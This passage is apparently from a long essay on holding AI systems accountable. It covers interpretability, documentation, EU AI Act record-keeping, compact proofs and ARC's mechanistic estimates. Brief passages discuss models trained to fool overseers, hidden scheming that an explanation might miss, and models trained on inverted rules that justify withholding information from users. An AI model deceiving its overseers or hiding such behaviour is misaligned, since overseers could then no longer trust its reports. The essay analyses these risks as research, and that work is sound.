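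On the evidence so far, they are probably right that no short and complete account exists. That counts against the strongest form of Barnes's premise, that overseers need access to everything the model knows. In a particular case, overseers may need very little. The vet needs only one sentence about kidneys, but that sentence is hard to find among everything else the model has learned when nobody knows to look for it.

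### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers a way to test whether people can learn from a model's internals at all. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its internal representations. This was knowledge that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of them current or former world champions. (A preprint of the work appeared in October 2023.)

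The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. For a given position, the researchers took the activations $a^+_t$ at each step $t$ of the chosen line and the activations $a^-_t$ of a line it had rejected. They then looked for a direction $v$ along which the chosen line scored at least as high at every step:

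$$v \cdot a^+_t \ \geq\ v \cdot a^-_t$$

To keep out irrelevant information, they favoured directions with few non-zero entries among those that satisfied this and similar constraints. They focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

This produced many candidate concepts, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished one on positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. The concept passed if this version improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if the researchers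 could reconstruct its direction better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, and it removed 27.1% of the remainder. Fewer than two candidates in a hundred passed both. Many of the rejected candidates were probably not deep ideas, since some directions applied only to a single position.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

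| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because this mix of results with an average of 0.85 implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts once. The gain would still be unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

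The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the lesson may only have primed the players to look for strange moves, although they think players this strong look for such moves anyway. They also mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty and call the result a proof of concept. Their method could only find concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, so it may have missed others.

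One of the puzzles shows the difficulty the players faced. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position, though the detour looks pointless. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

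So people apparently learned something from a model's internals that was new to them, or at least unfamiliar. Orgad and colleagues list the study among the few interpretability projects that demonstrated a practical use. But it is awkward support for writing a model's knowledge out, because the method doesn't produce descriptions and the grandmasters never saw names for the concepts. The researchers tried to describe one concept as a way of exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but warned that this might not capture it fully. They accept that it isn't obvious what the concept's example puzzles have in common.

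This fits Barnes's suspicion that examples teach some things better than words do. A set of puzzles with solutions is also a kind of record, since someone else can keep it and dispute a particular move. But it is hard to dispute a concept that nobody has stated, or to tell where it stops applying.

The scoring also raises a problem for oversight. The grandmasters earned points by agreeing with AlphaZero, which is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is much stronger than they are and winning is the only aim. But a vet supervising the kennel model needs to know enough to disagree with it, and a vet who learned in the same way to predict its plans would approve more of them, including the bad ones.

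## The case that accountability needs records whatever inspection shows

If a dog at the kennel died of kidney failure, its owner would want someone there to explain why they let a model plan the dogs' medicines, and to face consequences if the explanation was poor. Inspecting the model can't provide either of these, as with the dog pound's classifier. People who think accountability needs records regardless of progress in interpretability are mostly making some version of this argument.

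### What it takes to hold someone to account

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Courts, parliaments, auditors and journalists can all be forums. The consequences can be informal. Bad publicity can end a career, and an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be very effective at getting things put right. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

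On this definition, transparency helps with accountability but isn't enough for it. A company could publish its model's weights and a perfect explanation of each one, and still not owe anybody an answer. The model can't answer in the company's place either. A bank can lose a lawsuit and a manager can lose her job, but retraining a model, though it may prevent further harm, doesn't hold anybody responsible for harm already done.

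Bovens's definition doesn't mention documents, and a minister who answers a committee's questions from memory is giving an account. So the definition alone doesn't show that accountability needs *records*. The further reason is that accountability mostly concerns past conduct, and by the time the forum meets, the engineers may have left and the company may have replaced the model. Those who remain may misremember their reasons, or sincerely give wrong ones, like the people in the stocking experiment. A document written at the time doesn't rely on later memory, though its author may still have been dishonest.

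*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) takes a related requirement from Raji and colleagues' (2020) work on auditing inside companies, which is that outside observers should be able to reconstruct and assess how a system reached its decisions. Observers can do this only if the company kept records as it worked. An auditor who arrives two years later can inspect the saved model, but can't recover from its weights which other models the team rejected, which tests went badly, or who chose to release it anyway.

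People also act differently when they know they may have to answer for their decisions. Ashley Deeks (2019), a law professor, expects that if judges demand explainable AI when they review agencies' decisions, agency heads will insist on using it before anyone sues.

### Why a true description isn't a justification

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two problems that people often treat as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too complicated for a person to follow, and nonintuitive if a person can follow the rules but can't see why they make sense. Interpretability research tries to make models less inscrutable, but this may leave them just as nonintuitive.

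A credit-scoring system that Winnie Taylor described in a 1980 law review article shows how this can happen. Applicants who had lived at their current address for less than six months got 39 points. Their points fell to 30 after six months and to 27 after a year and a half, and didn't return to 39 until they had lived there for seven and a half years.

Nothing here is hidden, and anyone can work out the points by hand. But an applicant can't learn from the points why somebody who has just moved is a better risk than somebody who moved two years ago, or whether a lender should treat them differently. The pattern may have been real among the lender's past borrowers or an accident of a small sample, and the points would be the same in either case.

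People usually rely on intuition to get from a description of a model to a judgement about it. Selbst and Barocas discuss a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. This was true in the data because patients with asthma monitored their breathing, so they went to hospital sooner and received faster and closer attention there. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of safety would have endangered the patients who most needed care. Experts who read the rule could see that something was wrong, because they knew about asthma. If the model had linked the risk to skin cancer instead, they would have had no story to support the link or explain it away.

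People can also come up with an intuitive story too easily. Selbst and Barocas discuss the classifier from the first section that told wolves from huskies by the snow. They admit that, while writing about it, they disagreed over which animal had the snow behind it until they looked it up. They suspect that the story would have sounded equally convincing with the animals swapped.

This is a serious limitation for machine learning, since much of its value lies in patterns that nobody would have guessed. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company said this showed that those employees were informed consumers, which is possible but only a guess. Some legal scholars would make such a feature illegal by default if it disadvantages a protected group and nobody can explain why it works. Selbst and Barocas object that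 this rule would discard good patterns along with bad ones. The rule could even preserve discrimination, because a strange feature sometimes makes a model fairer.

Selbst and Barocas want developers to keep a record of the choices they made in building a model, their reasons and the options they turned down. A lender, for example, might train a model to predict defaults if it wants to avoid losses, or to predict profit per applicant if it wants the most profit. Developers also choose which data to collect, what to do about outliers and how much to spend on reaching people with little credit history. Selbst has proposed that developers publish the record as an impact statement, like the environmental ones American agencies have had to write since 1970. Alternatively, the documents could stay private until a regulator or a court asks for them.

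An analyst might be able to tell from a model's internals whether it predicts defaults or profits. But the internals don't show which options the developers rejected or how people use the output. One lender might reject everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%. A credit union might send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer who knows the members. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people who would accept an extortionate interest rate. All three could be running the same model, so a complete explanation of its internals would be the same for all of them.

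### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of a score from a model that uses income, debts, length of residence and some social media data. The applicant complains, an auditor examines the bank, and the case eventually reaches a court. Inspecting the model could answer some of their questions, but not most.

| Who asks | Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Which facts counted against me? | Inspection, or tests that change the inputs |
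| Applicant | Did the bank have those facts right? | The bank's file on the applicant |
| Auditor | Does the model rely on a stand-in for race? | Inspection, alongside statistics on who gets loans |
| Auditor | Which version ran that day, and could staff overrule it? | Logs and written procedures |
| Court | Why did the bank use social media data? | Development documents and testimony |
| Court | Did the bank turn down a fairer model that worked as well? | Development documents, and tests of the alternatives |

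American law has long given applicants a partial answer to the first question. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 introduced a requirement that lenders notify applicants of the specific reasons for a refusal. Selbst and Barocas wrote in 2018 that, under the rules, a bank couldn't just say that the applicant's score was too low. A sample form listed 24 reasons, such as "no credit file" or "length of employment", and most lenders picked from it because using it properly protected them legally.

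Even a true list of reasons can be arbitrary. Taylor imagined a scorecard with eight factors and an applicant who falls one point short. One more point on any factor would have changed the decision, so all eight are equally good reasons for the refusal. Yet the Federal Reserve Board advised that more than four reasons were unlikely to help an applicant. Inspection could confirm that all eight factors counted, but somebody would still have to decide which four to list in the notice. The choice depends on what the notice is for. An applicant who wants to reapply needs to know which factors they can change, while one who suspects discrimination needs to know which factors look suspicious.

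Lawyers and computer scientists proposed "counterfactual explanations" with the first kind of applicant in mind. The bank would tell the applicant the smallest change that would have got them the loan, such as $2,000 more in income. An analyst can find that change by running the model on altered applications, without looking inside it. Selbst and Barocas see the value of this advice but complain that it leaves the bank's rules unquestioned and the applicant to work around them.

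The advice is also useless if the bank has the facts wrong. If a clerk typed an income of $24,000 instead of $42,000, a perfect inspection would correctly show that the model relied on a low income. The applicant could find the mistake only by seeing what the bank had recorded.

Inspection is most useful to the auditor. A model with enough other data can infer race, so removing race from the application form does little to show that the model ignores it. A lender can knowingly use a stand-in for race and still list that feature truthfully in its notices. A causal test showing that the model relies on race would be much better evidence than anything in the notices. But the auditor would still have to show that the lender used this version of the model on the applicant, and that a loan officer didn't make the decision independently.

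Selbst and Barocas work through a lawsuit of this kind. Journalists discover that a credit model disadvantages black applicants, and some of those applicants sue. (Writing in 2018, Selbst and Barocas assume that the judge accepts unequal results as grounds for a claim under the 1974 Act.) The lender must then show a business need for the model, and the outcome may depend on whether an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative existed. When the applicants' lawyer asks the lead engineer why social media data should have anything to do with repaying a loan, she can only answer that the data shows it does.

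If the court accepts only intuitive reasons, the lender loses at this point. Otherwise, the lender may still have a defense if the engineer's team kept good documents. These might show that the team tested the model with and without the social media data and found that including it reduced the racial gap, or that more sensible features worked equally well but cost too much to measure. Neither defense is certain to succeed, and Selbst and Barocas consider the one about cost harder to judge. The documents could also help the applicants by listing the alternatives that the lender rejected.

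A supporter of inspection could fairly point out that an analyst can repeat the comparison by retraining the model without the social media data. That would show whether a fairer model was possible, but not whether the lender knew about it, which matters a great deal when the court judges the lender's conduct.

### What the law requires companies to write down

Banks faced some of these questions before the current generation of AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of relying on models. According to the summary in *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026), it expected a bank to document a model in enough detail for an independent party to understand how it operates, and to make the model's inputs and outputs traceable. It also expected the bank to submit the model to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective and informed reviewers who can compel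 changes. These reviewers are close to a forum in Bovens's sense, although they may work for the bank.

Selbst and Barocas consider the guidance a step in the right direction, but think its documentation mostly covers whether a model predicts well, with little about the values behind it. The guidance also told banks to have experts check that the results made sense, which brings back the problem of intuition. It didn't prescribe a way to examine a model's internals. A bank that used a scorecard could satisfy the independent reader by printing it. If the bank used a large neural network, the reader might not understand how the network operates even with a full account of how the bank built and tested it. Inspection could therefore become necessary in practice even where no rule mentions it.

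The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. Lawyers dispute how much information this requires. The GDPR also requires a written impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The company can keep the assessment private, but if it indicates a high risk, the company must consult the data protection authority.

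The EU's AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, quotes some of its main provisions as they stood after an amendment in July 2026. Together with provisions from the Act as adopted in 2024, they require the following:

- **Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV).** The provider must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", under point 2(b) of the annex. The 2024 text of the same point also asks for the main design choices and the rationale for them.
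- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use. Point 2(e) of the annex asks for an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs.
- **Logs (Articles 12 and 19).** The system must record events automatically as it runs, and the provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Storage (Article 18).** The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Providers that are financial institutions keep it with the records that financial law already requires of them.
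- **Explanation (Article 86).** A person affected by certain decisions can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

None of these provisions requires anyone to examine weights or activations. A bank could describe a model's general logic by saying what kind of model it is, what it predicts and what data it uses. Point 2(e) concerns what would help people interpret the outputs, which could be as simple as a better screen and some training for loan officers. An Article 86 explanation has to cover the system's part in the procedure, including whether a person could overrule it, and inspection can't reveal that. Mahale nevertheless calls research on models' internal mechanisms the obvious source of evidence for these filings, and tests whether two analysts would file the same account. A later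 section covers the results.

The request for design choices and their rationale is close to what Selbst and Barocas wanted, but it isn't yet binding. The amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and simplified the paperwork for smaller firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duty to keep documentation now starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, so a bank that refuses a loan in October 2026 doesn't yet have to keep the Act's ten-year file. For systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, the duty starts on 2 August 2028, according to the Institute's *Article 18* page.

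### Documents written to survive review

One objection is that companies write these documents knowing that a regulator or a court may read them. The engineer in the lawsuit could have made up a better answer, such as that people tend to have friends like themselves, so an applicant whose friends have poor credit is probably a poor risk. Selbst and Barocas note that a court looking for an intuitive reason might have accepted this, although she would know that it might have little to do with what the model had found. She could as easily put the same story in a design document. Compliance staff can learn to justify any decision, as the experienced official does, and Caputo's Dossier would be open to the same abuse.

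The history of credit notices suggests that this problem arises in practice. Congress hoped that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less inclined to discriminate. Selbst and Barocas think the notices catch only the crudest cases, in which a lender would have to lie about considering race. A lender that uses a stand-in for race can report its reasons truthfully and continue to discriminate.

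But some claims in a file are much harder to fake than others. Suppose the bank records in its file that on 3 March the team trained the model with and without social media data, and that including the data cut the gap in approval rates from 12 percentage points to 8. An auditor who has the saved data and code can run the comparison again. If the bank writes that it used the data because it wanted to widen access to credit, the auditor can do little except look for emails that contradict it. Regulators who want honest files should therefore prioritize tests and saved versions over statements of principle. The date also matters. A document written before the complaint may be generally defensive, but its author couldn't have tailored it to this applicant.

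Defenders of records can also reply, more boldly, that a stated reason can be useful even if somebody composed it afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a forum can't observe an actor's inner processes, so it judges the explanation the actor offers. An after-the-fact explanation still shows what the actor thinks would count as a good reason.

A stated reason can also constrain the later decisions of whoever gives it. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that $30,000 a year is too little for a $10,000 loan. If the bank lent the same amount to someone earning $28,000, it has to explain why. It might answer that the other borrower had no debts, which may well be true, but it has then revealed more about its rule, and the next applicant without debts can hold the bank to it. American employment law has worked in roughly this way since a Supreme Court case in 1973. An employer facing a plausible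 claim of discrimination has to give a legitimate reason for its decision, but nobody has to assume that this was the real reason, and the employee can try to prove that it is a pretext.

This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it depends on conditions that often don't hold.

The bank's reason for refusing an applicant has to be specific, since "you didn't meet our standards" commits the bank to nothing. Someone also has to be able to compare cases. A refused applicant never sees other people's files, so the bank can contradict itself for years unless an auditor, a journalist or a court gets access to those files.

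The reply is weaker still when a model writes the rationale. Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of three open models on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating. One version of each learned the ordinary rules, which came largely from Reddit users, and another learned inverted rules that favoured self-interest. Each model then faced 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a secret that a user was keeping from a partner. The inverted rules shifted the models' usual justifications from safety towards self-interest, and the models sometimes used respectable phrases such as "setting boundaries" to justify withholding information. But an instruction before the dilemma could override the training.

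The researchers see these rationales as a trail back to the training data, which doesn't require the rationales to be faithful. The same result makes it hard to treat a rationale as a commitment. A bank that gives an applicant a reason has some incentive to stand by it, because the applicant can embarrass or sue the bank. But a model's reasons can change as soon as someone edits its instructions. A rationale becomes a commitment only if the bank adopts it as its own and accepts the consequences when it turns out to be wrong.

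Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, are harsher about generated explanations. They call explainable AI "fool's gold" for policymakers who want transparency, and recommend models that people can interpret directly where these are suitable, even if they are somewhat less accurate. Their warning is a good one if the aim is to find out how a model reached its decision, because a rationale that may be false is a poor guide to the computation. An applicant can still contest such a rationale, provided that they have other evidence to set against it.

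Inspection could supply some of that evidence. If an analyst showed that the model refused the applicant because of their postcode, the bank's letter citing income would become evidence against the bank. Without the letter, the bank could accept the analyst's finding and claim that it had always considered postcodes a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

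## The case for explanations that machines check and nobody reads

Some researchers want explanations of models that a program can use, whether or not a person could understand them. An analyst's finding, a field guide and a bank's file are useful only if somebody can read them, and if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, there is no short and complete account of a large model for anyone to read. But a computer can check a mathematical proof with millions of steps, and anyone who trusts the checking program can rely on the result without following the steps. Plausible wording can't get a false explanation past a proof checker, and someone who distrusts the developer can rerun the check.

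### Proving that a model finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had a single attention head, which passes on a weighted mixture of the numbers. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time.

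The researchers wanted to prove that each model's accuracy was at least some figure. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on a model's weights never overestimates the model's accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is the calculation itself, carried out on one model's weights. Almost all the length is in the calculation, so the researchers measured a proof's length by counting arithmetic operations.

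The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, and running them all takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. Adding one number to each sequence would multiply the number of sequences by 64, and the researchers chose a length of four because they couldn't feasibly check longer ones.

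A shorter proof needs some knowledge of how the model works. The researchers studied the weights and found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One of their proofs uses this knowledge as follows, here for the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7:

1. Note the largest number, 50, and the last number, 7. The last one needs separate treatment because the model gives its answer from that position.
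2. List the simpler sequences that keep the same largest and last numbers, use only numbers from the original, and contain at most one other value. Examples are 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7.
3. If the model answers 50 for all of these, it must also answer 50 for the original. Roughly, this is because the head passes on a weighted mixture, so 12 and 31 together can't mislead the model more than the worse of them could alone.
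4. Check each simpler sequence once, since many originals share it, and assume that its numbers come in the worst possible order.

A simpler sequence now consists of a largest number, a last number, a third value and a count of how often the third value appears. That leaves 178,816 combinations, about one for every 94 original sequences. The program also computes five matrices in advance and reuses them, which saves far more work. In total it needs about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. It guarantees 95.3% accuracy. The missing 4.6 points arise because the proof counts a sequence as wrong if any of its simpler relatives might fail, even when the model gets the original right.

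Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, and 100 of them were shorter still. These 100 group all the numbers well below the largest one and assume the worst case for all of them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers lumped together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

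The trick in the last row addresses a problem with proofs that assume the worst about one part at a time. Suppose a model's score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number. For one value of that number the parts are 10 and 0, and for another they are 0 and 10. The sum is always 10, but a program that minimizes each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0. The researchers avoided much of this underestimation by moving whatever depends only on the shared number into one part before taking the minimum.

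These proofs resemble ablation. To test an explanation, analysts often ablate everything it leaves out and check whether the behaviour survives. The proofs in effect set the unexplained parts to whatever values would hurt the model's performance most, and they cover all 16.8 million sequences rather than a test sample, so they are a much stricter test than the ablations in the first section.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading explanations from any source, because an accurate explanation should give a higher guarantee and a simple one should give a shorter proof. The evidence for this is suggestive. Some of the short proofs assume that a single pattern accounts for all the model's attention scores. Guarantees tended to be higher for models where this assumption was closer to true, but even in the family of proofs with the clearest trend, its accuracy explained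 only 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

People still did most of the thinking here. They worked out the mechanism and designed the strategies by hand, and the long calculation was the only part nobody read. They also admit that the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the models.

### Small errors that accumulate

The main pattern in the attention scores was about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest should cause almost no error. But the scores are a product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the discarded parts combine in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

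Deeper models make this worse, as *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error after one layer, the error after the next is at most

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. If each layer could triple an error, an initial error of 0.01 might reach 590 after ten layers, even if none of them added anything. In practice most errors would grow far less, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

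The paper also outlines a way to write the proofs automatically using a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations of several layers at once as a sum of features. In principle, one general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, and obtained meaningful bounds within single layers but not for the whole model.

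Part of the trouble is that several features usually act on the same neuron, and the proof treats all but the strongest as error. The paper's main contribution is a measure of this overlap and some uses for it. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total. Penalising overlap during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. That should make future bounds tighter, but a guarantee for even a small language model still looks some way off.

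### Estimates that start from independence

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what typically happens instead of seeking worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano works, funded their project and has been developing such estimates for several years. Christiano accepted that imitative generalisation doesn't rule out rare catastrophic failures, and these estimates could help with them.

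Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the basic idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). An estimator presumes that two quantities are independent until it is given an argument that they aren't. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. If an analysis of the network then shows that the first two conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to 10⁻¹², a million times higher.

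ARC calls this kind of estimate a heuristic explanation or, more recently, a mechanistic estimate. The estimator may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a crude first analysis puts its average output at 0, and the first hundred inputs tested all give 1. A pollster would guess that the average is close to 1. ARC's estimator uses 1 for those hundred inputs and keeps 0 for the other 1,048,476, which gives an average of about 0.0001. It changes that average further only if it receives an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

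In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer gives a reason for the seemingly perverse idea of having machines check explanations that nobody reads. Training has heavily optimised the model to look good to people, and may have optimised it to fool them, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

ARC doesn't expect anyone to read these explanations. It imagines them written in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network's own weights and as hard to understand. It conjectures that for any type of network, an estimator given a suitable explanation of that length can do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. A second program would build the explanation by monitoring the network's training, using no more computation than the training itself.

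### How far ARC has got

The best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of simple layered networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. The method starts with the average and spread of the inputs. It then calculates, layer by layer, each neuron's average, the correlations between pairs of neurons and, if there is enough computing power, dependencies among three or four neurons at a time. It ignores more complicated dependencies.

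For networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, sampling needed around 1,000 times as much computation to match the method's accuracy. With four hidden layers, it needed 10 to 100 times as much, and with eight, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling. The method was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, whereas sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always have found no cases.

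These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but most of the current code's running time goes to overheads, which the researchers think they could fix. More importantly, the method has no good guarantees for trained networks, because training creates the sort of structure that it ignores. ARC is running a contest to improve the estimates, but that also uses random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the current round uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and closes on 17 October 2026.

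ARC can explain only very small trained networks. *AlgZoo* describes a collection of trained networks that ARC released in January 2026, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers.

Some researchers judge whether they fully understand a network by adding up, in bits, how surprising the facts are that an explanation had to look up in the weights, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. The total should not exceed the bits of selection that training put into the weights. For a network with ten parameters, they needed 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of weights, 4 for some comparisons and about 22 for two near-equalities. They judged that training had plausibly supplied these roughly 40 bits.

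The researchers have put a lot of work into a network with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. For example, one keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used the idea to build a better network by hand, which reached 99%. But they couldn't use it to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling could, so they don't consider it a good explanation, though many people would. They would consider matching sampling's efficiency a major breakthrough.

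So researchers are still very far from being able to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a model with billions of parameters. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and passing it to an estimator, and says that continued failure would be a huge red flag. A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also doubts that an explanation could reliably cover a model's hidden scheming, which contributes nothing to its ordinary performance, without also including a lot of irrelevant detail. Someone who had returned to ARC replied that ARC's answers were much clearer in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting.

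ARC's approach also has a weakness, especially for outside auditors, because ARC doesn't require its estimator to check that an explanation is true. ARC argues instead that the program that watches training will produce good explanations on average. That may be enough for a developer who ran the program, but an auditor who receives the explanation from a developer has to trust that the developer ran it honestly. A compact proof doesn't require this trust because it is valid no matter who supplied it.

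The auditor may not be able to start again from the finished model either. Winer notes that most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, studying them wouldn't help, which is one reason ARC wants to watch the training. An auditor who arrives two years later would need a trustworthy record of that training.

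### Proving that a decision followed a fixed rule

With cryptography, someone can show that they ran an agreed program without revealing its contents. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) proposed using this for official decisions, because publishing a decision rule can expose private information or help tax cheats avoid an audit, but keeping it secret leaves people unable to tell whether the agency followed it.

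One ingredient is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a breeder says she can tell two identical-looking huskies apart, but won't say how. A visitor takes the dogs behind a wall, either swaps their leads or doesn't, brings them back and asks her which he did. If she is bluffing, she has a 1 in 2 chance of being right each time, and about a 1 in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers the visitor should believe her, but he still doesn't know how she does it. Cryptographers can construct similar proofs for statements about computer programs.

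The other ingredient is a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. An agency combines its rule with a random string $r$ and publishes

$$c = H(\text{rule}, r)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Nobody can work out the rule from $c$, and the agency can't later find a different rule that gives the same code. A tax agency could use both ingredients like this:

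1. Before the tax year, it publishes a commitment to its rule for choosing whom to audit. If the rule involves chance, it commits to the random numbers as well.
2. When a taxpayer files a return, it publishes a commitment to the data it holds on her.
3. If it picks her for an audit, it gives her a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in the first envelope, applied to the data in the second, produces that result.
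4. She runs a program that checks the proof. If she sues, a judge can order the agency to reveal the rule privately, and the code will show whether it is the original one.

If the agency invents a special rule for a political opponent, the proof fails. A bank could use the same method to show which version of its credit model refused an applicant. If it also opened the second envelope for the applicant, she could spot a mistyped income. Publishing the code wouldn't always achieve as much. According to an essay on an LSE blog, a reviewer with the full code may still be unable to confirm a result, because they may not be able to recreate the state the system was in when it made the decision.

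Others have extended the idea. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) describes a scheme that posts commitments to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so that nobody can back-date a record. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and technology companies publish commitments to secret surveillance orders and prove that their actions are consistent with those commitments. Such a commitment is almost a record in the sense used here, because it is fixed at a known time and someone else can keep it. But until somebody reveals its contents, nobody outside the agency can read or question them.

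### Choosing what to prove

Even when a machine checks a proof, a person has to decide what it should prove. That was easy for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, because nobody disputes which number is largest and the researchers could give every sequence equal weight. Wu and colleagues mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physics as other areas where people can state the inputs and the goal exactly.

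The husky classifier is harder. Suppose somebody proved that it labels 99% of photographs correctly, where "photographs" means ones like those in the training set. The proof could rest entirely on the snow. It might even be shorter for that reason, because snow is easier to describe than a husky. It would be a perfectly valid proof, and since nobody would read it, nobody would notice the snow. (Two analysts could also prove similar bounds from different explanations of the same model, and a later section covers that kind of disagreement.)

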